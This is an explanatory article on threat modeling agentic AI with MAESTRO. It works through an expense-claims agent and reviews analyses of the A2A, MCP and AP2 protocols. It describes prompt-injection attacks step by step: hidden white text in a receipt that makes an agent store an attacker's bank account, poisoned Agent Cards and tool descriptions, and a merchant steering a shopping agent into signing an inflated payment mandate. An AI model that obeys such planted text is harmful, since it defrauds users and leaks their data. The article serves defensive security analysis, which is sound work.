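| 7. Overwhelmed reviewers | L5, L7 | An agent produces more decisions than people can check, and they approve bad ones |

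These patterns are easier to use than Huang's five categories because each describes a sequence that an analyst can look for. But they cover only some of the possible chains. Five of them involve exactly three layers, and there are 35 ways to choose three layers from seven. An analyst who checks only these patterns may miss a chain specific to the system.

To help analysts find threats that cross layers, the ten-phase *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* in the MAESTRO playbook puts more preparation before the search. The analyst describes the business (phase 1), maps the system's parts to layers (phase 2), and identifies likely attackers, including compromised agents (phase 3). In phase 4, the analyst groups the parts into zones by how much the company trusts them, then lists every crossing between zones and the checks that protect it. In phase 5, the analyst traces each valuable item, such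 as a password or a customer record, from its creation to its deletion.

The analyst starts looking for threats in phase 6, first within each layer and then across layers. To find cross-layer threats, the analyst checks the seven patterns, traces data flows that could raise an attacker's privileges, and looks for paths from low-trust zones to high-trust ones. The analyst then records each threat's layers, severity and likelihood in a register, along with a description of each attack chain.

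In the remaining phases, the analyst plans the controls (7), checks whether they exist in the code (8), assesses the remaining risk (9) and produces the final documents (10). Phase 8 has no equivalent in Huang's steps. An analyst who can't see the source code, perhaps because a vendor supplied the agent, must treat the controls as only planned unless there is other evidence that they work.

According to the MAESTRO playbook's *Quick Reference*, a full analysis takes two to five days. A light version for internal, low-risk systems takes two to four hours and can leave out L5 and L7. Users can also open the playbook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It asks about their system, then carries out four of the phases, including the search for threats. The user reviews and confirms the results, but could approve them too readily, as in pattern 7.

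### A worked example: the expense-claims agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to process expense claims. Employees email receipts to a claims address. The agent reads each receipt, looks up the rules in a policy store, saves notes in its memory and pays valid claims. It can pay up to $1,000 without approval, and the finance team reviews one claim in twenty.

| Layer | Part of the system |
|---|---|
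| L1 | A language model rented from a provider |
| L2 | The policy store and the agent's memory |
| L3 | The framework, with tools for reading email, searching policies, saving notes and making payments |
| L4 | The cloud server that runs the framework, the data stores and the logs |
| L5 | The logs and the finance team's reviews |
| L6 | A separate service that checks the agent's permissions |
| L7 | Employees, outsiders who can send email, and the bank |

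The framework exchanges data in both directions with the model, the data stores, the permission service and the outside world. It also sends records to the logs. That makes nine directed links between layers. Someone who broke into the server could reach the framework, the data stores and the logs, which adds three more.

This system has 12 of the 42 possible links, and they form only 22 of the 210 possible chains through three layers. All but one of the 22 have the framework in the middle, so it is the obvious place to start. Other designs would give different numbers, but few connect every layer directly to every other.

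#### From a receipt to a payment

An attacker can now exploit these links as follows:

1. The attacker emails a PDF receipt for a $940 hotel stay from an address that resembles an employee's (L7). A note in white type instructs the agent to pay hotel claims into a particular bank account from now on and to remember the change.
2. The framework (L3) extracts all the text, including the white type, and adds it to the model's input (L1).
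3. The model treats the note as an instruction and asks the framework to save it. The framework writes the account number to the agent's memory (L2).
4. The agent searches the policy store (L2), which correctly states that hotel claims under $1,000 need only a receipt.
5. The model requests a payment of $940 to the attacker's account. The permission service (L6) confirms that the agent may pay that amount, but doesn't check who sent the claim or who owns the account.
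6. The bank pays (L7). The logs (L5) show a hotel claim that followed the policy, and there is a 95 percent chance that nobody reviews it.

Two weeks later, an honest employee submits a claim for a hotel stay. The agent finds the note in its memory and sends that payment to the attacker too. Deleting the original email would not prevent this.

The attack returns to the framework layer (L3) after almost every step, so it isn't one of the 210 chains through three different layers. The analyst would find it in shorter pieces, such as L7 to L3 to L1 and L1 to L3 to L2, and join them. The attack also combines parts of several patterns in the playbook. The agent stores a false rule (pattern 1) and pays on behalf of someone with no right to the money (pattern 6). An analyst who checked each pattern separately might record two findings and miss the attack that connects them.

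The shortened review for single-agent systems would make this attack harder to find. The MAESTRO playbook's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* concentrates the layer-by-layer review on L1, L3, L4 and L6, but the attack enters through the mailbox in L7 and persists in the memory in L2. The analyst would still check four cross-layer patterns, including the two above, but would have studied the mailbox and the memory less closely beforehand.

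OWASP's own threat model of an expense agent describes nine threats. For example, instructions hidden in a document could make the agent approve large payments without checking them, or an attacker could submit slightly altered fraudulent claims until the agent accepted them as normal. OWASP lists the threats separately, so the analyst still has to work out how they connect.

#### Scoring the chain

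The MAESTRO playbook's *Risk Scoring Methodology* includes the matrix missing from Huang's post. It has four levels of likelihood, from unlikely to very likely, and four of impact, from low to critical. The table below numbers each scale from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two ratings. The ratings are illustrative.

| Finding | Layer | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
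| Anyone can email the claims address | L7 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Medium |
| The model follows instructions in a receipt | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Medium |
| The agent saves a false note | L2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |
| The payment tool accepts any bank account | L3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |
| The permission service ignores who sent the claim | L6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |
| Reviewers miss a false claim | L5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Medium |
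| The whole chain, with repeated thefts | L7, L3, L1, L2, L6, L5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | High |

A team that scored only the separate findings could leave them all until later in the quarter, the deadline for medium risks. The chain is a high risk, so the team should fix it within one or two sprints (the short work periods of a software project).

The chain scores higher only because of its impact. A chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, and it may be much less likely if several steps are uncertain. For example, five independent steps that each worked half the time would all succeed only about 3 percent of the time. This chain keeps a likelihood of 2 because its steps are closely linked, since a model that accepts the hidden note will probably go on to save it and request the payment.

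A small change in judgment can remove the difference. If the person reviewing L6 had imagined repeated thefts and rated the impact 3, that finding alone would have scored as high as the chain. Tracing the chain helps the reviewer see what the consequences could be, but the ratings are still opinions. The matrix also gives impact more weight than multiplication does. A critical but unlikely threat and a low-impact but very likely one both have a product of 4, but the matrix rates the first high and the second medium.

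#### Placing the controls

The analyst can put a control at each point where the attack passes from one part to another:

- At the mailbox (L7), accept claims only from employees who have signed in. This stops the outsider, though not someone who has stolen an employee's password.
- Before the main model sees the receipt (L1), have a separate model with no tools copy the date, amount and hotel name into a fixed form, and discard the rest of the text.
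- When the agent saves a note (L2), reject bank details and record where the note came from.
- At the payment tool (L3), accept an employee number instead of a bank account, and look up the account in the payroll records.
- At the permission service (L6), check that the claim belongs to the employee who is being paid.
- In the monitoring system (L5), alert the finance team whenever money goes to a new account.

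The payment tool is the best place to start. Once ordinary code chooses the account, text in a receipt can't redirect the money, even if the model treats it as true. This follows the MAESTRO playbook's recommendation that preventive controls should not depend on the model behaving as intended. Filtering the receipt is still worthwhile, but an attacker may find wording that gets past the filter.

The company also needs a way to find and delete every note that came from the malicious email, because prevention won't repair the damage from an attack that has already succeeded. This is possible only if the agent recorded the source of each note.

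The MAESTRO playbook has a formula for the risk that remains while a team is building its controls. The risk level is multiplied by 1 minus the degree of completion, where a partly finished control counts as 0.5. The chain is a high risk, which has the value 3, so one partly finished control reduces it to 1.5. When several controls address the same threat, only the most complete one counts, so a second partly finished control doesn't lower the score, even though an attacker would have to get past both. The playbook describes the formula as a starting point for setting priorities, and the analyst has to consider more than the score when a chain has several possible barriers.

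Changing the payment tool also doesn't prevent a simpler fraud, in which a dishonest employee submits a fake receipt and collects the money in their own account. The analyst would need to add that threat to the register and score it separately, and might recommend comparing claims with the company's travel bookings.

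## What did it find in the A2A and MCP protocols?

The expense agent worked for one company and used that company's own tools. Agents can use A2A to hand over work to other companies' agents. Huang and several co-authors have used MAESTRO to analyze both A2A and MCP.

### How an A2A exchange works

Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, give the example of an insurer's agent that handles a claim and needs a rental car for the customer. It passes this job to a rental agent. In the 2025 version of A2A, the exchange would work like this:

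1. The claims agent downloads the rental agent's Agent Card from a standard address on the rental company's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and the accepted ways to log in.
2. The claims agent logs in and sends a task, which has a unique ID and a first message asking for a car for ten days.
3. The rental agent starts work. It either sends progress updates over an open connection or replies once with the finished task.
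4. If the rental agent needs more information, such as the driver's age, it asks for it, and the claims agent replies under the same task ID.
5. The task ends as completed, failed or canceled. The rental agent returns its output, such as a rental agreement, as an artifact.

Messages and artifacts are made up of parts, which can hold text, a file or structured data. For a job that takes hours or days, the claims agent can provide a web address to receive updates. Both agents can use MCP to reach their own tools, such as the insurer's policy database and the rental company's list of available cars.

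The two agents share no memory or tools by default, so one can influence the other mainly through the cards, messages and artifacts they exchange.

### Fourteen threats in seven layers

Huang and Habler assigned each part of A2A to a layer, then listed threats and rated them.

| Layer | Parts of A2A | Threats and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The model behind each agent | Manipulated output (high); model extraction (medium) |
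| L2 | Message contents and document stores | Poisoned message parts (high); leaks of sensitive information (elevated) |
| L3 | The protocol, Agent Cards, A2A servers and message processing | Agent impersonation (high); message injection (high); protocol downgrade (medium); a server posing as a trusted company's (high) |
| L4 | Servers, networks and containers | Denial of service (high) |
| L5 | Logs and monitoring | Log manipulation (medium-high) |
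| L6 | Authentication, access controls and privacy policies | Stolen credentials (high); mishandled personal data (high); abuse of delegated authority (no rating) |
| L7 | Interactions between agents | A compromised agent harming others (high) |

They place A2A mainly in L3 and write that L7 becomes critical when several agents interact. Interaction between agents is the main reason to use A2A, yet they list only one threat in L7, compared with thirteen in Huang's general list.

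Nine of the fourteen threats are rated high, so the ratings are of little help to a team deciding where to start. They also don't follow a clear scale. Agent impersonation is rated high, with medium likelihood and high impact, while log manipulation is rated medium-high, with medium likelihood and "potentially high" impact.

#### False Agent Cards

An attacker could impersonate the rental company by registering a similar domain name, copying the company's Agent Card and changing the address for requests. If the claims agent finds this card, it sees the right name and skills and sends the customer's personal details to the attacker. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because it only protects the data on its way to the attacker's address. The attacker can also send back false results or malicious instructions.

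Huang and Habler suggest ten controls against a false server, including a digital signature on the card. The rental company computes the signature from the card's contents using a private key, and the claims agent checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes the address, the check fails.

However, an attacker can sign a false card with their own key, so the claims agent also has to know which key belongs to the real company. For this, Huang and Habler recommend a trusted registry of agents and a public log of genuine cards. They also recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection prove their identity with certificates. Some of their other suggestions, such as decoy servers that attract attackers, would help investigators more than they would help the claims agent.

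#### Message injection

An attacker can also put malicious content into the messages themselves. For example, a compromised rental agent might reply that it needs the complete claim file to confirm the booking. If the claims agent complies, it could send medical reports that have nothing to do with the car. Huang and Habler consider message injection highly likely and warn that agents may pass malicious messages on to each other without a person seeing them.

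They recommend signing every message, checking its format and filtering its content. A signature would show if someone altered a message in transit, but a compromised rental agent can sign its own malicious messages. Filtering is also difficult because a request for a claim file looks ordinary. Their L2 advice to limit each agent's access to sensitive data would help more in this case, because a claims agent can't send medical reports it can't open.

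The same attack fits two other entries, manipulated output in L1 and poisoned message parts in L2. In all three, the attacker starts by placing malicious content in a message, so an analyst could easily record one problem three times.

#### Abuse of delegated authority

A customer who asks the claims agent to arrange a car gives it some authority to act for them. The agent often receives this authority as an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. Suppose the token lets its holder read and change the customer's policy. If the claims agent forwards the token to the rental agent to prove that the customer is insured, the rental agent could use it to cancel the policy.

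Huang and Habler cover this threat in one sentence, about flaws that let agents exceed their permissions. It is the only one of the fourteen with no rating, and they don't describe how an attack would happen. Their three controls are explicit user consent, detailed auditing and strict token validation. For the car rental, the insurer could issue a token that only confirms the customer's cover and expires within minutes. Delegating work is the purpose of A2A, so this threat deserved a fuller analysis.

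#### The cross-layer examples

The post has only two examples of threats that cross layers, each a sentence long. In one, an attacker puts malicious code in a message (L3), and the receiving agent retrieves and leaks sensitive data (L2). In the other, an attacker uses stolen credentials (L6) to send malicious messages (L3). Neither example has its own rating or controls, and the stolen credentials largely repeat a threat listed in L6.

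### A second analysis of A2A

Habler and colleagues reduced the list to ten threats and tagged eight of them with more than one layer. The last column gives one of several controls they propose for each threat.

| Threat | Layers | A proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | L3, L4 | Signed cards |
| Task replay | L2, L3 | A single-use number in each request |
| Badly formed messages | L2 | Strict format checks |
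| Server impersonation | L4 | Mutual TLS |
| Cross-agent task escalation | L3, L7 | Credential checks for every task |
| Artifact tampering | L2, L3 | Signed artifacts |
| Insiders hiding their actions | L3, L6 | Separation of duties |
| Supply chain attack | L4, L6 | Scans of outside software |
| Forged or stolen tokens | L3, L4, L6, L7 | Strict token validation |
| Poisoned Agent Card | L1, L2 | Sanitized card contents |

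The tags show which layers a threat involves, but not the order of events. They also differ from those in the earlier post, even though Huang and Habler worked on both. Server impersonation moved from L3 to L4. No threat in the new list has an L5 tag, although one of them involves an insider turning off the logs.

#### The poisoned Agent Card

An attacker can exploit an Agent Card without impersonating anyone, by hiding instructions in fields such as a skill's name, description or examples. A poisoned card for a car rental agent might describe its booking skill and then add that other agents must include the customer's full claim history with every request. The claims agent's model reads this text while deciding which rental agent to use, and may follow the instruction. This is prompt injection, and it can succeed before the claims agent sends any messages.

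Habler and colleagues recommend treating the card as untrusted input. Their controls include allowing only certain characters, converting special characters to a harmless form and checking that each field has the right type of content. These measures can stop hidden code, but the instruction about claim histories would pass all of them because it is an ordinary sentence. The researchers also suggest a Content Security Policy, which restricts what a web page can load in a browser but doesn't affect how a model interprets text.

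A stronger defense would be to keep the descriptions of unfamiliar agents away from any model that can read customer data. The insurer could approve a few rental companies in advance and let ordinary code choose between them.

#### Task replay

In a replay attack, an attacker gets a copy of a valid request and sends it again. The connection is encrypted, so the attacker might get the copy from a log or a compromised server. The request contains valid credentials, so the rental company could book and bill for a second car. The company can't detect the replay from the task ID alone, because the claims agent reuses the same ID when it sends more information.

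Habler and colleagues propose adding a nonce, a number that the sender uses only once. The server stores each nonce and rejects any request that repeats one. A timestamp lets the server reject old requests, so it doesn't have to store every nonce forever. The sender also adds a message authentication code, computed from the request with a secret key, so that an attacker can't get an old request accepted by changing its nonce or timestamp.

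They also recommend making tasks idempotent, so repeating a request has the same effect as sending it once. If the rental company allows only one booking per claim number, a repeated request returns the existing booking. This also protects against accidental repeats, such as when the claims agent tries again after losing its connection.

#### The two case studies

In the first case study, agents from several software vendors edit and review documents through one company's A2A server. In the second, agents in different departments analyze sensitive data through a central server that combines their results. Habler and colleagues list threats to each system in all seven layers, then three cross-layer weaknesses. They rate the likelihood of an attack as high for the document system and medium-high for the data system, and the impact as high for both.

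The most specific cross-layer weakness is that one department's agent could send an artifact poisoned with false data (L2) and corrupt the combined analysis, which the case study assigns to L1. The proposed controls include federated learning, in which departments train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any individual. These methods protect confidentiality, but hiding each department's data can make false figures harder to spot. Habler and colleagues also recommend strict auditing of the combined artifacts, which is more relevant to this attack.

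The layer labels are less consistent for task replay. The threat list tags it L2 and L3, the document case study describes it as passing from L3 to L6, and the data case study from L3 to L4. An analyst who relied on these labels could assign the same problem to three different teams.

Neither analysis of A2A includes an attack on a running system, a measurement of how often models follow the instructions in a poisoned card, or a test of the proposed controls. Huang created MAESTRO and co-wrote both analyses, so they show how the method's creator uses it but are not independent evidence that it works.

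### The grid operations assistant

*A Primer on Model Context Protocol (MCP) Secure Implementation* (Huang and Chen, 2025) presents an assistant for people who run power grids. Its MCP server has three tools, which analyze electricity demand, estimate the risk that equipment will fail in certain weather, and draw charts. All the data is simulated.

MCP divides the agent's loop among three programs. The host passes questions to the model, the client forwards the model's tool requests, and the server runs the tools. Huang and Chen mapped these parts to MAESTRO's layers as follows.

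| Layer | Parts of MCP | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The model | Prompt injection; model stealing |
| L2 | Server | Altered or stolen data |
| L3 | Server and client | Flaws in software libraries; malformed messages |
| L4 | Host and server | Expensive operations that overload the system; leaked passwords and keys |
| L5 | Host and server | False log entries; harmful sequences of harmless-looking tool calls |
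| L6 | All parts | Evasion of weak input checks; poor records |
| L7 | Client, host and model | Tool misuse; goal manipulation |

Huang and Chen call prompt injection the main way to start an attack. They put the injection in L1 and its effect, a harmful tool call, in L7. This is clearer than Huang's original threat lists, which didn't mention prompt injection.

#### Insecure tools and missing checks

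To illustrate the threats, Huang and Chen used four deliberately insecure tools from a separate sample project:

- A tool for adding database records puts the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker can add commands of their own (L2).
- Another tool runs any database command it receives (L7).
- A third reveals the server's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys (L4).
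- The last returns every record without checking who is asking (L2 and L6).

They claim that an attacker could delete the whole table through the first tool by adding a second command after a semicolon. That attack would fail because Python's SQLite library returns an error if it receives two commands in one call. The tool is still unsafe, since an attacker could include a query that copies other people's data into the new record.

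The grid assistant has no such database, and its tools don't change any records. Its weak point is the outage tool, which relies on weather figures supplied by the model. In the published code, a wind of 60 km/h on a dry day at 25 °C gives a risk score of 0.17, which counts as high. If a malicious weather report led the model to supply a wind speed of zero, the score would be 0.05, which counts as low, and the operator might not send a repair crew. Huang and Chen don't analyze this threat, even though it is more specific to a power grid than anything in their table.

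Their controls cover each part of MCP:

- The server should keep user text separate from database commands, check every input and give each tool only the permissions it needs.
- The host should restrict the model to approved tools and inspect its requests.
- The client should record the conversation and ask the user to confirm risky actions.

Fetching the weather directly from a trusted service would protect the outage tool better than checking for valid numbers, because a false wind speed of zero would pass that check.

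The analysis also shows signs of haste. Just before the threat model, the post contains a chatbot's reply that begins "Of course" and promises to add a security section to the guide, so a language model probably drafted at least part of the analysis. The post's client code also calls a function missing from the host code, so any question that needed a tool would end in an error message instead of an answer.

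#### Poisoned tool descriptions

Huang and Chen concentrate on tools with careless code and say little about servers that are malicious from the start. An MCP server describes its own tools, and the model uses those descriptions to choose between them, so a malicious server can mislead the model with a false description. MAESTRO's *MCP Integration Guide for Agentic AI Threat Modeling* later added this threat to L3, with the example of a tool that is described as reading an invoice but deletes records. The attack closely resembles a poisoned Agent Card, since in both cases an outsider writes text that the model uses to decide which agent or tool to trust.

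In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI also includes poisoned descriptions in a separate list of nearly forty MCP threats. The Coalition argues that existing frameworks, including MAESTRO, assume that components behave predictably. This criticism doesn't fit MAESTRO well, because Huang and Habler discuss unpredictable models throughout their A2A analysis.

The coalition also cites evidence missing from the MAESTRO analyses. Researchers showed that instructions hidden in a support ticket could make a coding assistant expose private tables through an MCP server for Supabase, a database service. In MAESTRO's terms, prompt injection (L1) led to stolen data (L2) because the server had more access than it needed.

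### What later versions changed

#### A2A

A2A's developers have since addressed several of these weaknesses. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out in March 2026, and its improvements include signed Agent Cards, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* show that its connector still used version 1.0.0 in November.

According to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, cards gained a field for signatures in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to create and check them. The publisher converts the card to a standard form before signing it, so that harmless differences in spacing or order don't make the check fail. Huang and Habler had recommended signed cards in April 2025. Ghumare cites their analysis as a warning about false cards but does not credit it with the change.

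*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that signing cards remains optional for publishers, that clients should check any signature they find, and that each operator decides which signers to trust. The vendor AgentLair (2026) reported in May that almost no publishers signed their cards. A2A also has no standard registry of agents, though a registry was one of Huang and Habler's main defenses against impersonation.

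A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the signer approved it, but a dishonest company can still sign a poisoned card. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) adds that nothing inherently ties a card's claims to the software that is running. If an attacker took over the rental company's server, the company's signed card would still pass the check.

Version 1.0 of A2A has clearer rules on delegated authority. An agent that needs further permission can pause a task and ask for it, but the pause doesn't authorize anything, and permission for one step doesn't automatically cover later ones. Credentials should travel by a separate channel so that intermediate agents can't read them. Knowing a task's ID should not be enough to see the task. These rules address much of what Huang and Habler left vague, although developers still have to implement them correctly. Payments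 fall outside A2A and have their own protocol.

Protocol downgrade is still possible in some systems. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, a request that doesn't state its version counts as version 0.3. The official software libraries can support both 0.3 and the newer version during the transition, so a company that wants to rule out downgrades has to stop accepting 0.3.

#### MCP

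The biggest changes to MCP's security concern access tokens. The June 2025 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025), published five days before Huang and Chen's analysis, required clients to name the server for which they wanted a token. Each server must check that a token was meant for it, so that a malicious server can't take a user's token and use it elsewhere. WorkOS, which sells login software, wrote in 2026 that developers still often left out this check.

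The July 2026 revision added protection for clients that deal with several login services. An attacker who runs one of these services may trick a client into sending it a login code from another. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers now require clients to check which service issued a code before using it, and to keep the credentials from each service separate. Clients can still accept responses that don't name the issuer, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the draft release leave the requirement to reject them to a future version.

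The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, so attackers can no longer hijack them at that level. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier to include in later requests. The server then has to check that the basket belongs to the person making the request, or anyone who learns the identifier could use the basket.

Authorization is still optional in MCP, and the rules for tokens would not apply to the grid assistant as published because its client and server communicate directly on one computer. Under the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), such systems should take credentials from the environment instead. Huang and Chen's warning about tools that reveal environment variables is therefore especially relevant.

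None of these changes prevents prompt injection, because a model that follows hidden instructions may be using a valid token. The July revision does make it easier for a server to ask the user for confirmation during a tool call. Supabase, for example, plans to do this before running queries that delete data. But the attack demonstrated on its MCP server exposed private data without needing to delete any, so a confirmation limited to deletions would not have stopped it.

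## What did it find in the AP2 payments protocol, and were the threats real?

*Beyond the Mandate*, the August 2026 study of AP2, tested threats on a running system, which the analyses of A2A and MCP had not done. The researchers used MAESTRO to catalog 48 threats, scored them, and carried out attacks that covered the eight most severe. They attacked their own test system because nobody had yet publicly released a complete AP2 system.

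### How AP2 authorizes a purchase

In an ordinary online purchase, a person presses the button to pay, and the shop takes that as consent. When an agent makes the purchase, the shop needs other evidence that the user agreed. AP2 provides it through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed the agent to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

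- The Shopping Agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The Merchant sets out the items and prices in a checkout and confirms that the agent may buy them.
- The Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment after checking that the agent may use it.
- The Merchant Payment Processor takes the payment.
- The Trusted Surface is a screen that shows the user what they are agreeing to and obtains their consent.

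One company can play several roles. The Shopping Agent normally uses a language model. The Trusted Surface must not use one, and the other three roles may, as long as ordinary code carries out every check. Wherever a model handles the communication, the specification treats the agent itself as "a potential attacker".

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the Merchant that the agent may buy specific items. A Payment Mandate shows the Credential Provider, the processor and sometimes the card network that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the checkout that the Merchant signed, which is a short code computed from the checkout's contents. If anyone later changes the price, the checkout's hash will no longer match the one in the mandates.

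A user who is present sees and approves the final checkout, while one who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits such as a maximum price. In AP2's example of the second case, the agent assembles a cart and picks the open mandates that fit. It then fills in "closed" mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. The verifiers check that the closed mandates stay within the limits the user signed.

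The specification doesn't define how the agent decides what to write in a mandate, and most of the problems in the study's main example arise during that decision.

### The $80 camera

A user asks for one camera costing no more than $50 and lets the Shopping Agent buy it later. The Shopping Agent is a group of smaller agents, and one of them, the consent agent, compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. It originally had to raise an alarm if the amount was too high or a restriction was missing. A recent update reworded its instructions so that it now accepts exceptions that the circumstances seem to justify.

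A dishonest merchant exploits this by claiming in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorization and that the recipient of the money will be identified at checkout. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no recipient. The Shopping Agent copies these terms into the open Payment Mandate, and the consent agent accepts the merchant's explanation. The Trusted Surface then shows the user a camera expected to cost $50, and describes the $80 ceiling and the missing recipient as room for adjustment at checkout. After the user approves, the merchant issues a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs.

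Every check succeeds. The merchant's signature on the checkout is genuine, the hashes match, the agent's key is the one named in the open mandates, and $80 is within the signed limit. But the user has paid 60 percent more than they asked to. AP2 also lets the parties use mandates as evidence in a dispute, and here the evidence would favor the merchant.

The user could have noticed the $80 ceiling, so the attack depends partly on the user trusting a reassuring screen. The researchers treat a screen that hides the signed terms as a separate threat.

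One proposed defense is to have ordinary code decide when to raise an alarm, so that rewording a prompt can't weaken the rule. Another is that text from a merchant may report a price but must never raise a limit. The Trusted Surface should also display the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on the recipient, and refuse a maximum above the user's own. For that last check, it would need to get the $50 limit directly from the user, because the merchant might also be able to influence a figure supplied by the agent.

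### Earlier work on AP2

There was already evidence that merchants could influence a shopping agent in this way. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on the first version of AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, which never happened without the instruction.

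They also posed as a customer who wanted other people's payment details. The agent exposed another user's data in two of ten trials, even though the mandates worked as designed. They recommend checking identity outside the model.

These are small samples from one model and one shopping request. At the 95 percent confidence level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70 percent, and two out of ten are compatible with a rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. The ranking attack didn't complete a purchase by itself, because the user still had to approve the cart.

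Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), a team at eBay, examined what happens to mandates when agents retry a request or send several at once. This can break AP2's assumptions about how often an agent uses a mandate and for what. Version 0.2 added protection against reuse, but it relies on the agent to obey one of its rules, which forbids presenting another open mandate until the agent has a rejection receipt for the previous one. Since AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, a careful verifier would keep its own record of used mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* still lists replay among the threats to version 0.2.

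Ken Huang had also applied MAESTRO to AP2, in *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (Huang and Huang, 2025). Huang and Huang list six threats under STRIDE and about twenty more across the seven layers, from biased product choices in L1 to manipulated reputation scores in L7. They offer sample code as a defense but report no attacks against that code. Their sample for blocking prompt injection removes web formatting tags from the user's input, which would leave a plain English instruction in a merchant's catalog untouched. They also report that AP2 cut fraud from 2.1 to 1.15 percent in 10,000 simulated transactions, but they don't explain how the simulation worked.

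### How the researchers built the catalog

*Beyond the Mandate* describes each threat by who attacks, where, why, and with what access or knowledge. It also records when in the purchase the attack could happen and which system designs it affects.

| Part of the model | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | 5 | The life of a purchase, from preparing the agents to keeping evidence for disputes |
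| Deployment architectures | 5 | Ways to arrange the agents and their tools |
| Actors | 4 | Users, merchants, developers or operators, and outsiders |
| Attack surfaces | 11 | Seven roles and services, the A2A and MCP channels, signed records, and outside data such as catalogs |
| Capabilities | 18 | Fourteen kinds of access, such as control of a signing key, and four kinds of knowledge |
| Goals | 6 | Unauthorized payment, altered mandates, stretched permissions, stolen data, denial of a real purchase, and blocked payments |

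In the camera example, the actor is a merchant that works through the catalog and the MCP channel and controls what its pricing tool returns. Its goal is to get a valid signature on terms the user didn't intend.

AP2 doesn't specify how companies should arrange their agents, so the researchers analyzed five possibilities.

| Architecture | Arrangement | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
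| A1 | One agent for the shopper and one for the merchant, with no MCP tools | The starting point for comparison |
| A2 | The same, but each side has its own MCP server | Attacks through tools |
| A3 | Several agents on each side | A faulty or malicious agent can mislead its colleagues |
| A4 | A marketplace that represents many sellers | The seller who sets the terms can stay hidden |
| A5 | One MCP server used by both sides | A single compromised server can influence both |

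Companies can combine these designs. The camera attack, for instance, needs several agents (A3) and separate tools (A2).

MAESTRO contributed the seven layers, which the researchers used to identify and label threats, and they set rules for the labels. A threat belongs in L1 only if it depends on how a model behaves. If an attacker changes a tool's description or settings, the threat goes in L2, L3 or L7, depending on what the change affects. Rules like these would have helped with the A2A analyses, which put the same attack in different layers. The rules don't settle every case, though. The researchers put poisoned tool descriptions in L7, while MAESTRO's own guide to MCP puts them in L3.

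The layers are less informative about the attack surfaces. The Shopping Agent belongs to six of the seven layers, all except L5, so knowing its layers hardly narrows the search.

The researchers supplied the phases, architectures, actors, capabilities and goals, along with the tests and the scoring rules they adopted. None of their evaluations compares the catalog with one made by the same people without MAESTRO, so there is no way to tell how many of the 48 threats they would have found anyway.

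### The 48 threats

The researchers grouped threats in the finished catalog by which part of AP2's protection fails, rather than by layer, so that threats in a group would tend to have similar remedies. An attack that breaks several protections goes under the one that breaks first.

| Family | What fails | Threats | Rated High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The mandate doesn't express what the user wanted | 10 | 2 |
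| Authority spoofing | Verifiers attribute a signature or request to the wrong party | 9 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | A role relies on malicious or altered software, tools or registries | 13 | 3 |
| State binding | An approval loses its link to the right transaction, time or conditions | 9 | 1 |
| Accountability | The records can't show who was responsible | 7 | 1 |

Some of the listed threats don't need an attacker. An agent may fill in a missing limit instead of asking the user, which produces a mandate that allows too much. Complying with a legal duty to delete personal data may destroy the evidence needed in a dispute. Old signatures may become easy to forge while companies still rely on them as proof.

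Other threats involve no hidden instructions. A merchant's agent could use ordinary, polite arguments to persuade a shopping agent to lower its defenses, and these would contain nothing for a filter to block. Several agents could also each take a permitted step and together produce a mandate that goes beyond the user's request.

### Scoring the threats with AIVSS

To rank the threats, the researchers used version 0.5 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which OWASP publishes and of which Ken Huang is a lead author. AIVSS combines two scores out of 10. CVSS, a standard measure in software security, reflects how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much harm would follow. The agentic score adds up ten features that could make the harm worse, including autonomy, memory, use of tools and contact with other agents. Each feature counts as 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and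 1 if fully present. The formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + agentic score) ÷ 2 × 0.97

The 0.97 multiplier applies to attacks that someone has demonstrated but that criminals are not yet known to use. The researchers gave no credit for defenses because they wanted to measure the risk before a company added any.

Poisoning the agent's context before signing, as the merchant did with its catalog, has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agentic score of 6.5. Multiplying their average, 7.4, by 0.97 gives 7.2, which is High. High scores run from 7.0 to 8.9, and Medium scores from 4.0 to 6.9. Eight threats reached High in at least one architecture, and none reached Critical, which starts at 9.0.

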